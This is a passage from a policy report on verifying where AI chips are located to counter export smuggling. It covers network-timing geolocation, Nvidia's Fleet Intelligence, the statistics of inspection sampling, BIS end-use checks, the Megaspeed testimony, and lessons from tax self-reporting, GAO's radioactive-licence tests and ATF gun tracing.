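The measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre its provider had claimed, and the V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The limits in the table assume the speed of light in fibre, and would be 50% larger if they assumed its speed in a vacuum. In the Sofia run, the timings could not exclude Reykjavik. They also could not have excluded many places that Alpay and Alpay did not test, since a circle with a radius of 3,168 km around a European city covers most of the continent.

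One of the 169 landmarks that replied in the B200 test had to be thrown out because its reply time was less than a millisecond, though its registered location was much too far away for that. The recorded location was probably wrong. A system for checking registry entries therefore also needs accurate records of where its landmarks are.

These are good results for a cheap method, but the machines belonged to ordinary rental companies with no obvious reason to cheat. The landmarks timed the computer's network connection, while a separate measurement produced the chip's fingerprint, so a smuggler might be able to put the connection in one country and the chip in another. For the timing to count as evidence against a smuggler, the chip itself should sign the replies that the landmarks time.

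According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary system of that kind has worked on Nvidia's H100. By December 2025, Nvidia had also privately demonstrated its own location software, which used the chips' security features and timed their communication with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said its accuracy was on a par with other internet-based services, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Accuracy at that level could mean anything from identifying the right city to placing a chip in the wrong country.

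*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a full system would take two to four years and describes its precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald think officials and companies could have it running in about a year. "Relatively low" seems right for finding a particular building, but slightly too pessimistic for showing that a chip in Singapore is not in China.

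Cost estimates have risen since 2024, when Brass and Aarne expected a simple system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Part of the difference may come from network size. Ansari describes a plan with several dozen landmarks, while AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Even at $12.5 million a year, the landmarks would cost less than the servers in a single large smuggling case.

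### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips, is the closest thing to a working system of this kind. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional tool and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is mainly for maintenance, and customers use it to find overheating chips, failing memory and idle machines.

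The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each computer that contains GPUs. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, workload, errors, the links between chips, and the versions of drivers and firmware. It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's technical post, the agent cannot change the computer's settings, and customers can read its source code to see what it collects. Jacobs adds in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the agent to switch chips off.

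Customers can group computers by site and, according to Nvidia's documentation, produce inventory reports for the whole fleet. Such a report would already contain much of a registry entry. The technical post does not explain how Nvidia would check that a group of computers is at the site the customer gave.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. It offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and runs the check daily or on request. It can list Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but does not verify them cryptographically. This gap is strange because the H100 can attest to its identity and was the chip in the early location prototype. The gap also matters because many of the known smuggling cases involve Hopper chips, and for those chips an auditor would have to rely on what software on the owner's computer reports.

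Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a respectable start, but Megaspeed alone had imported more than that.

#### The November 2026 requirement

Jacobs thought the original service was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. But in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in the region to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

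Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that it would require the service for all neocloud providers outside the United States.

How far a location check can be trusted depends partly on who runs it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will verify locations, but according to Nvidia's own statement, customers will. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. If a neocloud runs the check and sends the result to BIS, that result is a self-report with some cryptographic backing. The owner has fewer chances to interfere if BIS or Nvidia can query the chips directly.

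Nvidia has not disclosed when the requirement starts or how it will check locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. Nvidia also has not said how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar. The most obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a company that refuses to comply. This should work on a neocloud that wants next year's chips, but not on a shell company that plans to place one order and disappear.

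The requirement also leaves out many buyers. It would have covered Megaspeed, but not a foreign university or a company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use. Smugglers who know the rule have a reason to claim they are not neoclouds.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that network timing therefore cannot detect diversion while chips are in transit or storage. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the repacked servers might never have replied to a landmark. The H100s that a Malaysian shell company kept in a rented data centre for some weeks could have answered correctly while there and then stopped responding.

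Officials could set a deadline for a new chip's first reply, then use the registry to find chips that missed it and chips that have stopped replying.

Officials would still have to work out why a chip was silent. It may have broken, or the owner may be keeping it as a spare, moving it to another hall or running it on an isolated network for security. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Fist and Grunewald had estimated a 5 percent failure rate for A100s in heavy use, although technicians can repair some failures without replacing the chip. At the lower rate, a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 45 chips a year, so officials would have good reason to visit if 2,000 went silent in one week.

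IAPS compares location checks to the registers of stolen mobile phones. A network can refuse to connect a phone whose identification number is on the register. Chip registries lack this means of enforcement, because a cluster of AI chips can train a model on local data without any outside connection, whereas a stolen phone is not much use without a network. Brass and Aarne discuss chips that would stop working, or work more slowly, if nobody could verify their location. Such a feature would give smugglers a reason to keep their chips responding to location checks, but it could also shut down an honest owner's data centre because of a network fault.

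Supporters of location checks mostly accept that skilled smugglers could evade them. Brass and Aarne compare the checks to an email spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. They argue that companies with a reputation to lose would rarely risk cheating, and that smugglers would have to keep their deception consistent at all times. A government that did not mind being caught could still cheat, but it would have to spend money on false locations and might occasionally make a mistake. This seems a reasonable defence of the checks for export enforcement, but it is less reassuring for a treaty, because the government under suspicion may have the most skill and money.

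Supporters also reply to the complaint that the technology is unproven. Chip industry trade associations have called for years of further review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, answers that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as technically feasible. A former Intel firmware engineer named Petrie told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia. Both replies are convincing that Nvidia can build the feature, and its own demonstrations have largely settled that question, but the replies do not show how well the feature would resist someone trying to break it.

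For chips that stop answering, Avellar and Grunewald recommend running network timing continuously and having officials use video checks or site visits when something looks wrong. That should help with silent chips, but not with a chip whose key someone has stolen, because a decoy computer would answer every challenge on time and nothing would look wrong.

Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to extract 2,400 keys, which would be slow and would probably damage some of the chips. A thief who stole the maker's signing key could do much more harm by issuing certificates for chips that do not exist. A registry could limit that harm if landmarks accepted only the public keys that the maker had recorded at the factory, since the keys of invented chips would not be among them.

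## What do physical inspections add?

A smuggler who has extracted a chip's key can use a decoy computer to answer every location check, but an inspector who opens the server will find an empty slot. Unlike landmark servers, inspectors can also find chips that are switched off and machines that are missing from the register. But inspectors need permission to enter the building, and their findings apply to one site on one day.

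### What an inspector can establish

Reading labels proves little, since auditors in the Super Micro case allegedly counted labelled replicas. A stronger test is to disconnect the server from the outside network, connect the inspector's own laptop and ask the chip to sign a random number, so that a chip in another city can't answer in its place. An operator might still hide a substitute chip in the building, so the inspector should also run a heavy workload on the chip and check whether the server's power use rises.

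Chips still in boxes often complicate inspections. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that some equipment was still boxed and awaiting installation when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites an earlier report that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. An inspector can open such a box, but the chips must be installed in a working server before they can be tested.

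Picking entries from the register and looking for the chips will reveal missing chips, but never unlisted ones. To find unlisted machines, an inspector also has to pick machines on the floor and look them up in the register. Neither method will reveal a room that the operator keeps locked, so inspectors would also want the building plans and electricity bills.

### How many chips must an inspector check?

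Testing every chip at a large site could take weeks, so inspectors would normally check a random sample. Suppose a share *f* of the listed chips is missing. A single random check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a chip that is present, and n checks have a (1 − f)^n chance of all doing so. This gives:

chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance.

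| Share missing | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site, unless the site is small. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 checks have a 95.6 percent chance of finding a gap at a site with 1,000 chips and a 95.2 percent chance at a site with 100,000. At small sites, the formula overstates the work. If three chips are missing from a site with 300, the inspector needs 189 checks, not the 299 the formula gives.

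But governments care about the number of missing chips, and even a small share of the chips at a huge site is a large number. An inspector who checks 59 chips at a site with 100,000 and finds them all has only ruled out a loss of about 5,000 or more. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing, the inspector needs 29 checks at a site with 10,000 chips, 299 at a site with 100,000 and 2,995 at a site with a million.

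Inspectors would save time by checking whole racks, but this can make the sample much less likely to reveal missing chips. If a smuggler removed entire racks, checking four racks of 72 would amount to only four random checks, even though the racks contain 288 chips. The chance of noticing a 1 percent loss would then be about 4 percent, far lower than with 299 random checks of individual chips.

Honest sites will often fail inspections as well. If late paperwork after repairs has left 0.5 percent of a site's entries wrong, an inspector who checks 299 entries has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one wrong entry. A single wrong entry is poor evidence of smuggling, so a sensible procedure would be to give the operator a short time to explain it, then enlarge the sample if the explanation fails.

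### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random. If the operator chooses which hall to show, the missing chips can all be from another hall, and the inspector will then find no gap no matter how many chips they check. Inspectors could prevent this by having a computer draw the serial numbers at random after the inspectors arrive.

It also assumes short notice. With a week's warning, an operator can bring back chips from elsewhere or fill the racks with replicas.

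If smugglers can copy identities, the inspector will count each replica as a real chip. Replicas help the smugglers even if the inspector recognises half of them, because the inspector then needs 119 checks, rather than 59, to be 95 percent sure of noticing a 5 percent loss.

Finally, the formula assumes that no chips move between sites during the count. Suppose a company lists 5,000 chips at each of two data centres but has only 5,000 in total. If the inspectors visit on different days and rely on labels, the company can truck the chips to the second site between visits, relabel them and pass both inspections.

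Cryptographic keys would prevent much of this, because each chip's key would match only one registry entry. Even with a week's warning, an operator could not produce a chip that is in Shanghai unless there was time to ship it back. Keys do not help with unlisted machines, which the operator could move out before the visit. To find those, inspectors have to arrive unannounced or watch the exits.

### The nuclear model

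The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used this kind of sampling for decades. Each country declares its stock, and plant operators keep accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors compare the accounts with the declarations and measure a random sample of the items. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, they usually don't need to measure the contents again.

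The IAEA plans its samples to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a store has 500 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief would need only four cans, or 0.8 percent of the stock, so inspectors would have to check about 260 cans for a 95 percent chance of noticing the theft.

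Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they come in whole units that can be counted. A plant that processes plutonium in liquid form can only measure it approximately, so its accounts never balance exactly. Chips are also expensive enough that operators have their own reasons to keep track of them.

In other respects, chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Instruments can detect plutonium's radiation through the wall of a can, but a boxed chip gives off nothing to measure. Seals work well on containers that can stay closed for years, but not on a rack that technicians repair every few weeks. Governments have also agreed to accept IAEA inspections, and no such agreement exists for chips.

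Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips. Unlike the significant quantity for plutonium, which can stay the same for decades, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as chips get faster and algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. It also warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large training run, so inspectors could not safely ignore them.

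#### An inspection scheme for chips

The same report, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes something close to the nuclear system. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, because the scheme needs no new technology. More generally, they think inspectors with more access can often do without technical tools that are not ready yet.

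The scheme requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres and to stop chip smuggling, both of which may be difficult. Smuggling matters because a camera at a declared site cannot record chips that never arrived there. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater may be a well-funded and skilled government. They suggest adding interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they expect to work well. They add that fewer governments would have to take part if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries.

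Cameras seem better suited to chips than seals are. If cameras cover the doors, technicians can work freely inside and inspectors need to account only for equipment that leaves. Huang made a related argument in May 2025, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is true of a full rack, but someone could carry out a single processor module by hand, so guards would also have to search bags.

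### How often does the United States inspect?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its inspections end-use checks. A specialist selects a shipment, and an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

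Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers abroad in June 2025. If that number was typical of the year, each officer averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, across all the types of goods that BIS controls. An officer with that workload could hardly have tested 299 chips on each visit.

In July 2026, Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the proposed budget would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, and the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. His head of enforcement, Peters (2026), had said in February that resources were "spread thin" and were not keeping up with the growing volume and complexity of diversion.

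A modest programme for AI chips might fit within that budget. If one officer needs a week to inspect a data centre properly and can manage 40 a year, annual visits to 500 sites would occupy 12 or 13 officers full time. That is about half of the 25 BIS had abroad in July and a fifth of the 65 it wants. The week per site is a guess, and a site with a million chips would take longer.

#### Checks that nobody finished

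In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Coverage was probably better than this ratio suggests, since many of those exports would have been ordinary goods that didn't need a visit.

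BIS's follow-up on its checks is harder to defend. Of the 642 checks it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 other cases the result was unsatisfactory, but specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that leads to closer screening of future licence applications. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot send reminders about overdue checks.

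#### Targeted checks and random checks

BIS targets its checks rather than choosing them at random. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand for suspicious transactions. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main targeting guide. One searched records going back 12 months, and another as far back as five years. Before a visit, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both.

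BIS has good reasons to work this way. Officers who follow up suspicious shipments should find more violations than officers who pick shipments at random, and they generally need cooperation to enter a foreign company's premises. But nobody can put results gathered this way into the sampling formula. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 (5.6 percent) unfavourable and another 94 "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address. These figures describe shipments that specialists already considered risky. To estimate how many AI chips are missing overall, BIS would also need some random checks.

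### What Nvidia's inspections found

In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China, and Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Five parties involved in smuggling said they had tried to evade Super Micro's checks. A person close to Super Micro said some customers had copied serial numbers onto other machines, and some smugglers had changed the numbers in a server's operating system.

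In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang nevertheless said there was no evidence of diversion and that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". That November he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia which records supporting such claims its audit committee had seen.

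Huang had also said that Nvidia reviewed all of Megaspeed's installations and counted every unit, according to Cotidianul's *Șeful Nvidia, pus la zid în Congresul SUA*. But according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips at Megaspeed's data centres, although more than half of the 136,000 GPUs Megaspeed had imported were Blackwells. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, the teams saw at most about 7 percent of the Blackwells. An Nvidia official said staff had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse stock made up the difference.

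#### The December 2026 testimony

On 1 December Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for about 11 hours. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the Republican majority's summary, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company, or why it had stopped the sales. A count of chips means little without the number sold, though a chief executive might not remember such figures. *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, in The Korea Times, reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. On 2 December Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a closed-door interview that lawmakers from both parties said contradicted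 Huang's.

At the public Senate session on 3 December, Huang said that the teams that visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres had reported no evidence of diversion. He also said that Teter had stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, so the apparent refusal came before Huang's "no diversion" interview in November. Huang told the senators that he did not remember when he had learned of the decision and had heard the details only that week.

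Warren did not accept that Nvidia had counted everything. She said Huang must have "counted with his eyes closed", given reports that the chips were turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Korea Times reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and said it was still investigating.

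#### How an honest sample can find nothing

Nvidia's teams may have accurately reported what they saw. Suppose a customer's records list 10,000 chips, with 6,000 installed and 4,000 in boxes, but 1,000 of the boxed chips are gone. If the seller's staff test 299 installed chips, all 299 will work, and the seller can truthfully report that it found no diversion. If they instead picked 299 chips at random from the whole list, they would expect to find about 30 missing.

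A seller may also be sampling the wrong companies. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Nvidia can visit the buyers it knows about, but if a later buyer diverts the chips, even a perfect inspection of every known customer could miss the diversion unless the inspectors started from a list of chips and asked to see particular ones.

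A customer can keep chips in a data centre until the inspectors have gone and then ship them elsewhere. A second visit at short notice would catch this, but only if the seller had recorded the serial numbers during the first visit.

In their March 2026 letter, Warren and Senator Jim Banks asked for independent, in-person checks of end users before BIS reauthorised any licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Independent inspectors would still encounter closed boxes, so they would need a rule for when a customer refuses to open them. The simplest rule is to count every chip in a closed box as missing until someone opens the box. In the example above, the customer would then have to account for 4,000 chips, which would give it a good reason to let the inspectors look.

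## How far can self-reports be trusted?

Inspectors can visit only a few sites a year, so most of a chip registry would consist of what people report. Reports are most reliable when someone else has separately reported the same thing. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), US taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income when employers or other third parties also report most of it, and about 55 percent when third parties report little or none of it.

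### Who can supply an entry

A registry can get information about a chip from its holder, from someone else who knows they have it, or from the chip itself, in a signed message over a network. The message can't show who owns the chip, so the registry has to get that from people.

The holder knows the most, including which hall a chip is in and whether it still works, but a holder who has sold chips illegally has the strongest reason to lie. The seller knows the buyer's name, the date and the quantity, but usually little about what happens after delivery. Freight companies, landlords, lenders and repair firms each know some of the rest.

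Self-reports are quick and take little work, since a data-centre operator already has an inventory for maintenance and could send officials a copy the same day. They also commit the holder to a claim. An operator that has never told officials anything can say that it sold the missing chips years ago, but one that signed a list of 1,024 serial numbers in March has to produce those chips or explain where they went. Inspectors can also use the list to know which chips to look for.

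A false statement can itself be an offence, and it may be easier to prove than smuggling. Prosecutors would have to show that the signatory knew the chips were not at the address, but they would not have to show how the chips got to Shanghai. A promise about the future, like the one Gigabyte obtained from its Malaysian customer, is weaker because nobody can test it until the customer breaks it.

### Comparing the seller's report with the buyer's

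Suppose a seller reports delivering 1,024 chips and the buyer reports receiving 512. A simple program could flag the gap the same day, but it couldn't show why the reports differed. Half the shipment might be late, the seller might have billed for chips it never sent, or the buyer might have left half the chips off its report to sell them. If both companies listed serial numbers, officials would know which 512 chips to ask about and could check the freight company's delivery receipts.

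Two reports are much better than one if their errors are independent. If sellers and buyers each get 5 percent of entries wrong, both will be wrong about only 0.25 percent of deliveries, or one in 400. Even then, the two wrong figures will usually differ, and the program will flag the mismatch. But if one person controls both companies, that person can make the false figures agree.

| Seller's report | Buyer's report | What really happened | What officials see |
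|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 delivered | 512 received | The buyer hid half the chips | A gap of 512 |
| 1,024 delivered | 1,024 received | Both lied, and the chips went to another country | A perfect match |
| 1,024 delivered | 1,024 received, then silence | A shell company sold the chips and dissolved | A match, then a missed report |
| 1,024 delivered abroad | None, because the buyer has no duty to report | Unknown | A transfer that nobody has confirmed |

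The situation in the second row is a real possibility, because people on both sides of a smuggling deal can profit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that two of the seller's own managers worked with the buyer. Officials would then need a report from someone who doesn't share in the profit, such as the landlord of the data centre where the buyer claimed to have put the servers.

A shell company can report honestly until it shuts down. If every holder had to confirm its stock each quarter, officials would notice a missing report within about three months, but in one known case a Malaysian shell company kept its 2,400 chips for only weeks. Investigators would learn a last known address and a rough date from the missed report, but by then the chips would be in China and the company would have no assets to seize.

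When an owner sells chips to a buyer outside the registry's reach, officials could keep the chips on the seller's account until the buyer confirms the transfer. Shavit proposed a similar rule for chips lost on the way from the factory. Such a rule would make owners reluctant to sell to anyone who refuses to report, but it would also inconvenience honest owners whose buyers live in countries that don't take part.

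Matching the seller's report against the buyer's checks only the handover, even if both reports are honest. A buyer who plans to smuggle 1,024 chips next month has a strong incentive to report all of them correctly today.

### What tax data show

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has some of the best data on self-reporting because it audits random samples of tax returns. For 2015, it audited about 14,200 individual returns. The IRS found that taxpayers misreport 1 percent of income when a third party both reports the amount and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. They misreport 6 percent when a third party reports the amount but withholds nothing, and 55 percent when there is little or no third-party reporting.

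Most of the difference in misreporting, the drop from 55 percent to 6, is therefore between income that others mostly don't report and income that they do. But a new reporting rule wouldn't necessarily cut misreporting by that much, because much of the least visible income belongs to sole proprietors, such as plumbers and gig workers. They have to work out their own business expenses, which gives them more chances to cheat or make mistakes.

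Some misreporting is clearly honest error. GAO estimated from a sample that audits of about 21.5 million sole proprietors would show 65 percent understating their business income, by about $13,500 on average, 28 percent reporting it correctly, and 7.5 percent overstating it, by about $3,500 on average. Nobody overstates income to evade tax. The IRS can't reliably separate evasion from error, and registry officials would have the same trouble with a wrong serial number.

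Auditors miss a lot too. IRS audits for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS then estimated what its auditors would have found if they were all as good as the best one, which raised the figure to $278 billion. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why its auditors missed so much. Chips are easier to count than income, so chip inspectors should miss less.

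These numbers are also getting old. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains that the latest projections, for the 2022 tax year, still rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the IRS has delayed the update it planned for autumn 2025. The projections put individual underreporting at $381 billion. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by the budget research group CRFB, attributes about 47 percent of that to income with little or no third-party reporting.

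Self-reporting nevertheless works fairly well in the tax system, where Americans pay about 85 percent of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. The ranking of the three groups probably carries over to chips, but the percentages do not, because the IRS leaves income from illegal activities out of its estimates. A smuggler's false report is more like hiding that income than like a plumber overstating expenses.

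Employers also report wages every year, whereas a chip seller reports a sale once, so no one like the employer would confirm to a registry a year later that the buyer still has the chips. The best substitutes are parties with a continuing interest in the chips, such as a landlord who supplies the power or a bank that has accepted them as collateral.

### Fake companies that bought radioactive material

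GAO has tested another kind of control, the licensing of radioactive materials, by trying to cheat it. Hospitals and industrial firms use radioactive sources to treat cancer and inspect welds, but terrorists could put the material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads it with ordinary explosives. Buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licences under an agreement with the NRC. Regulators sort the sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous.

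For category 1 and 2 radioactive sources, the United States has a registry close to the one researchers propose for chips. Companies must report when they make, ship, receive, disassemble or dispose of a source, with its serial number, by the end of the next business day. Before a sale, the seller must also check the buyer's licence with the regulator, by phone or through an online system. The online system compares the buyer's recorded stock with its licence limit and refers the seller to the regulator if the stock exceeds the limit.

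None of this is required for category 3 radioactive material, which can still cause permanent injury. A seller can accept a copy of the buyer's licence instead, a gap that GAO's investigators exploited three times.

#### 2007: a licence by post

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. They applied for a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for one company and from a state regulator for the other. An NRC examiner phoned with corrections and asked the applicants to certify that they would return their machines to the company's office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification anyway. The NRC posted them a genuine licence about four weeks after they applied.

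The investigators altered the licence to remove its quantity limit and faxed it to two suppliers, who both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many machines as they had requested, with a volume discount. A supplier's representative said his company did not check the terms of faxed licences with the NRC. The investigators withdrew the other application when the state examiner said she would visit the office first.

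The NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007, the day GAO told it the results. Less than two weeks later it issued new guidance, which generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before a new applicant could get a licence.

#### 2016: an empty office

For the test published in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies and rented a vacant space for each, but did nothing to make them look like working businesses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that regulators turned down two of the companies after visiting. One regulator asked for a state business licence and tried to verify the safety officer's work history, which GAO had invented. Another wanted to see the storage container installed and the warning signs up.

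The third regulator accepted the investigators' assurances that they would build the facilities and hire staff later, and issued the licence at the end of the visit. This regulator used the longest application form of the three and had satisfactory ratings in its latest review. One that refused had recently been under heightened oversight for staffing problems. The detailed form was little help because the official didn't check the answers.

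The investigators used the licence to get one supplier to agree to sell them a category 3 source, then altered the licence and got a second supplier to agree to sell them another. Together, the two sources would have amounted to category 2, which is subject to much stricter controls. The NRC responded with training, and in 2019 it updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, with questions about security.

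#### 2022: no regulator at all

For the next test, investigators bypassed the regulators by setting up five shell companies with websites and forging licences from images found online, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American suppliers sold them category 3 radioactive sources. The investigators paid, confirmed that the packages had arrived, and refused delivery so that the shippers never lost control of the material.

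They also tried to buy from a foreign supplier, which phoned the state regulator to check the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) notes that US rules did not require the supplier's call and that making it was against the supplier's financial interest.

The NRC proposed a rule that would have made sellers verify category 3 licences. But in March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, and the NRC ended the effort that April (Federal Register, 2024). As of March 2026, GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. The NRC had postponed work on QR codes and other features that would make licences harder to forge, and expected to finish it in early 2027.

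The regulator is reluctant partly because it disagrees with GAO about the risk. The NRC (2007) said that a bomb made from the machines GAO could have bought at the time would give off about as much radiation as a CAT scan. GAO also counts economic damage, and cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million although it involved less than a category 3 quantity.

#### What a chip registry could take from this

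GAO ran far too few tests to give a failure rate. It also never tried to buy category 1 or 2 sources, because sellers have to verify those licences, so the tests don't show whether the stricter system would stop a determined buyer. But they are convincing evidence that a document the buyer hands over is no more reliable than a self-report, even if a government issued the original.

A chip seller can have a harder time verifying a buyer's claims than a seller of radioactive sources, because there may be no authority to ask. A company needs a licence to possess a dangerous radioactive source anywhere in the United States, but a Malaysian data centre doesn't normally need one just to own chips. A registry could serve as that authority if it let sellers check, before shipping, whether a buyer exists, how many chips it already has and whether its site has room for more.

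The 2016 test also suggests that buyers could avoid reporting thresholds by splitting their purchases. Under the CNAS draft's threshold of 100 chips in three months, a smuggler with ten shell companies could buy 1,000 chips in that time without triggering a report, unless officials added up purchases by companies with the same owner.

### How quickly a first-sale record goes stale

When US police recover a gun they suspect was used in a crime, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it. ATF follows the serial number from the maker or importer, through wholesalers and dealers, to the last known retail buyer.

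ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that the bureau identified a purchaser for about 80 percent of the 515,121 guns that police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing. Dealers who close down must send ATF their sales records, and ATF used such records in 46 percent of the traces police requested in 2022 and 2023. A chip registry could require the same of resellers that close, although a smuggler's shell company would probably not send its records.

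The buyer's name is much less useful for finding who has the gun now. Of the guns that police recovered in 2022 and 2023 and ATF traced to a buyer, police found about 13 percent with that buyer and 56 percent with someone else. The remaining 31 percent had no known possessor. Among guns with a known possessor, the buyer still had about 19 percent. The median time between sale and recovery was 2.9 years in 2023.

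These figures almost certainly exaggerate how fast ordinary gun records go out of date. ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample, and a gun that stays at its buyer's home is rarely traced. A study of chips found in China would have the same bias, because it would leave out the chips that stayed where they were supposed to be.

Chips should be easier to track than guns in some ways. They have fewer owners, and selling a 1,500-kilogram rack takes more planning than selling a pistol. But a registry that stopped at the first sale would have the same weakness as a gun trace. Investigators would quickly have someone to question, but that person might be a shell company's former director who doesn't know where the chips are or won't say.

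### Making false reports expensive

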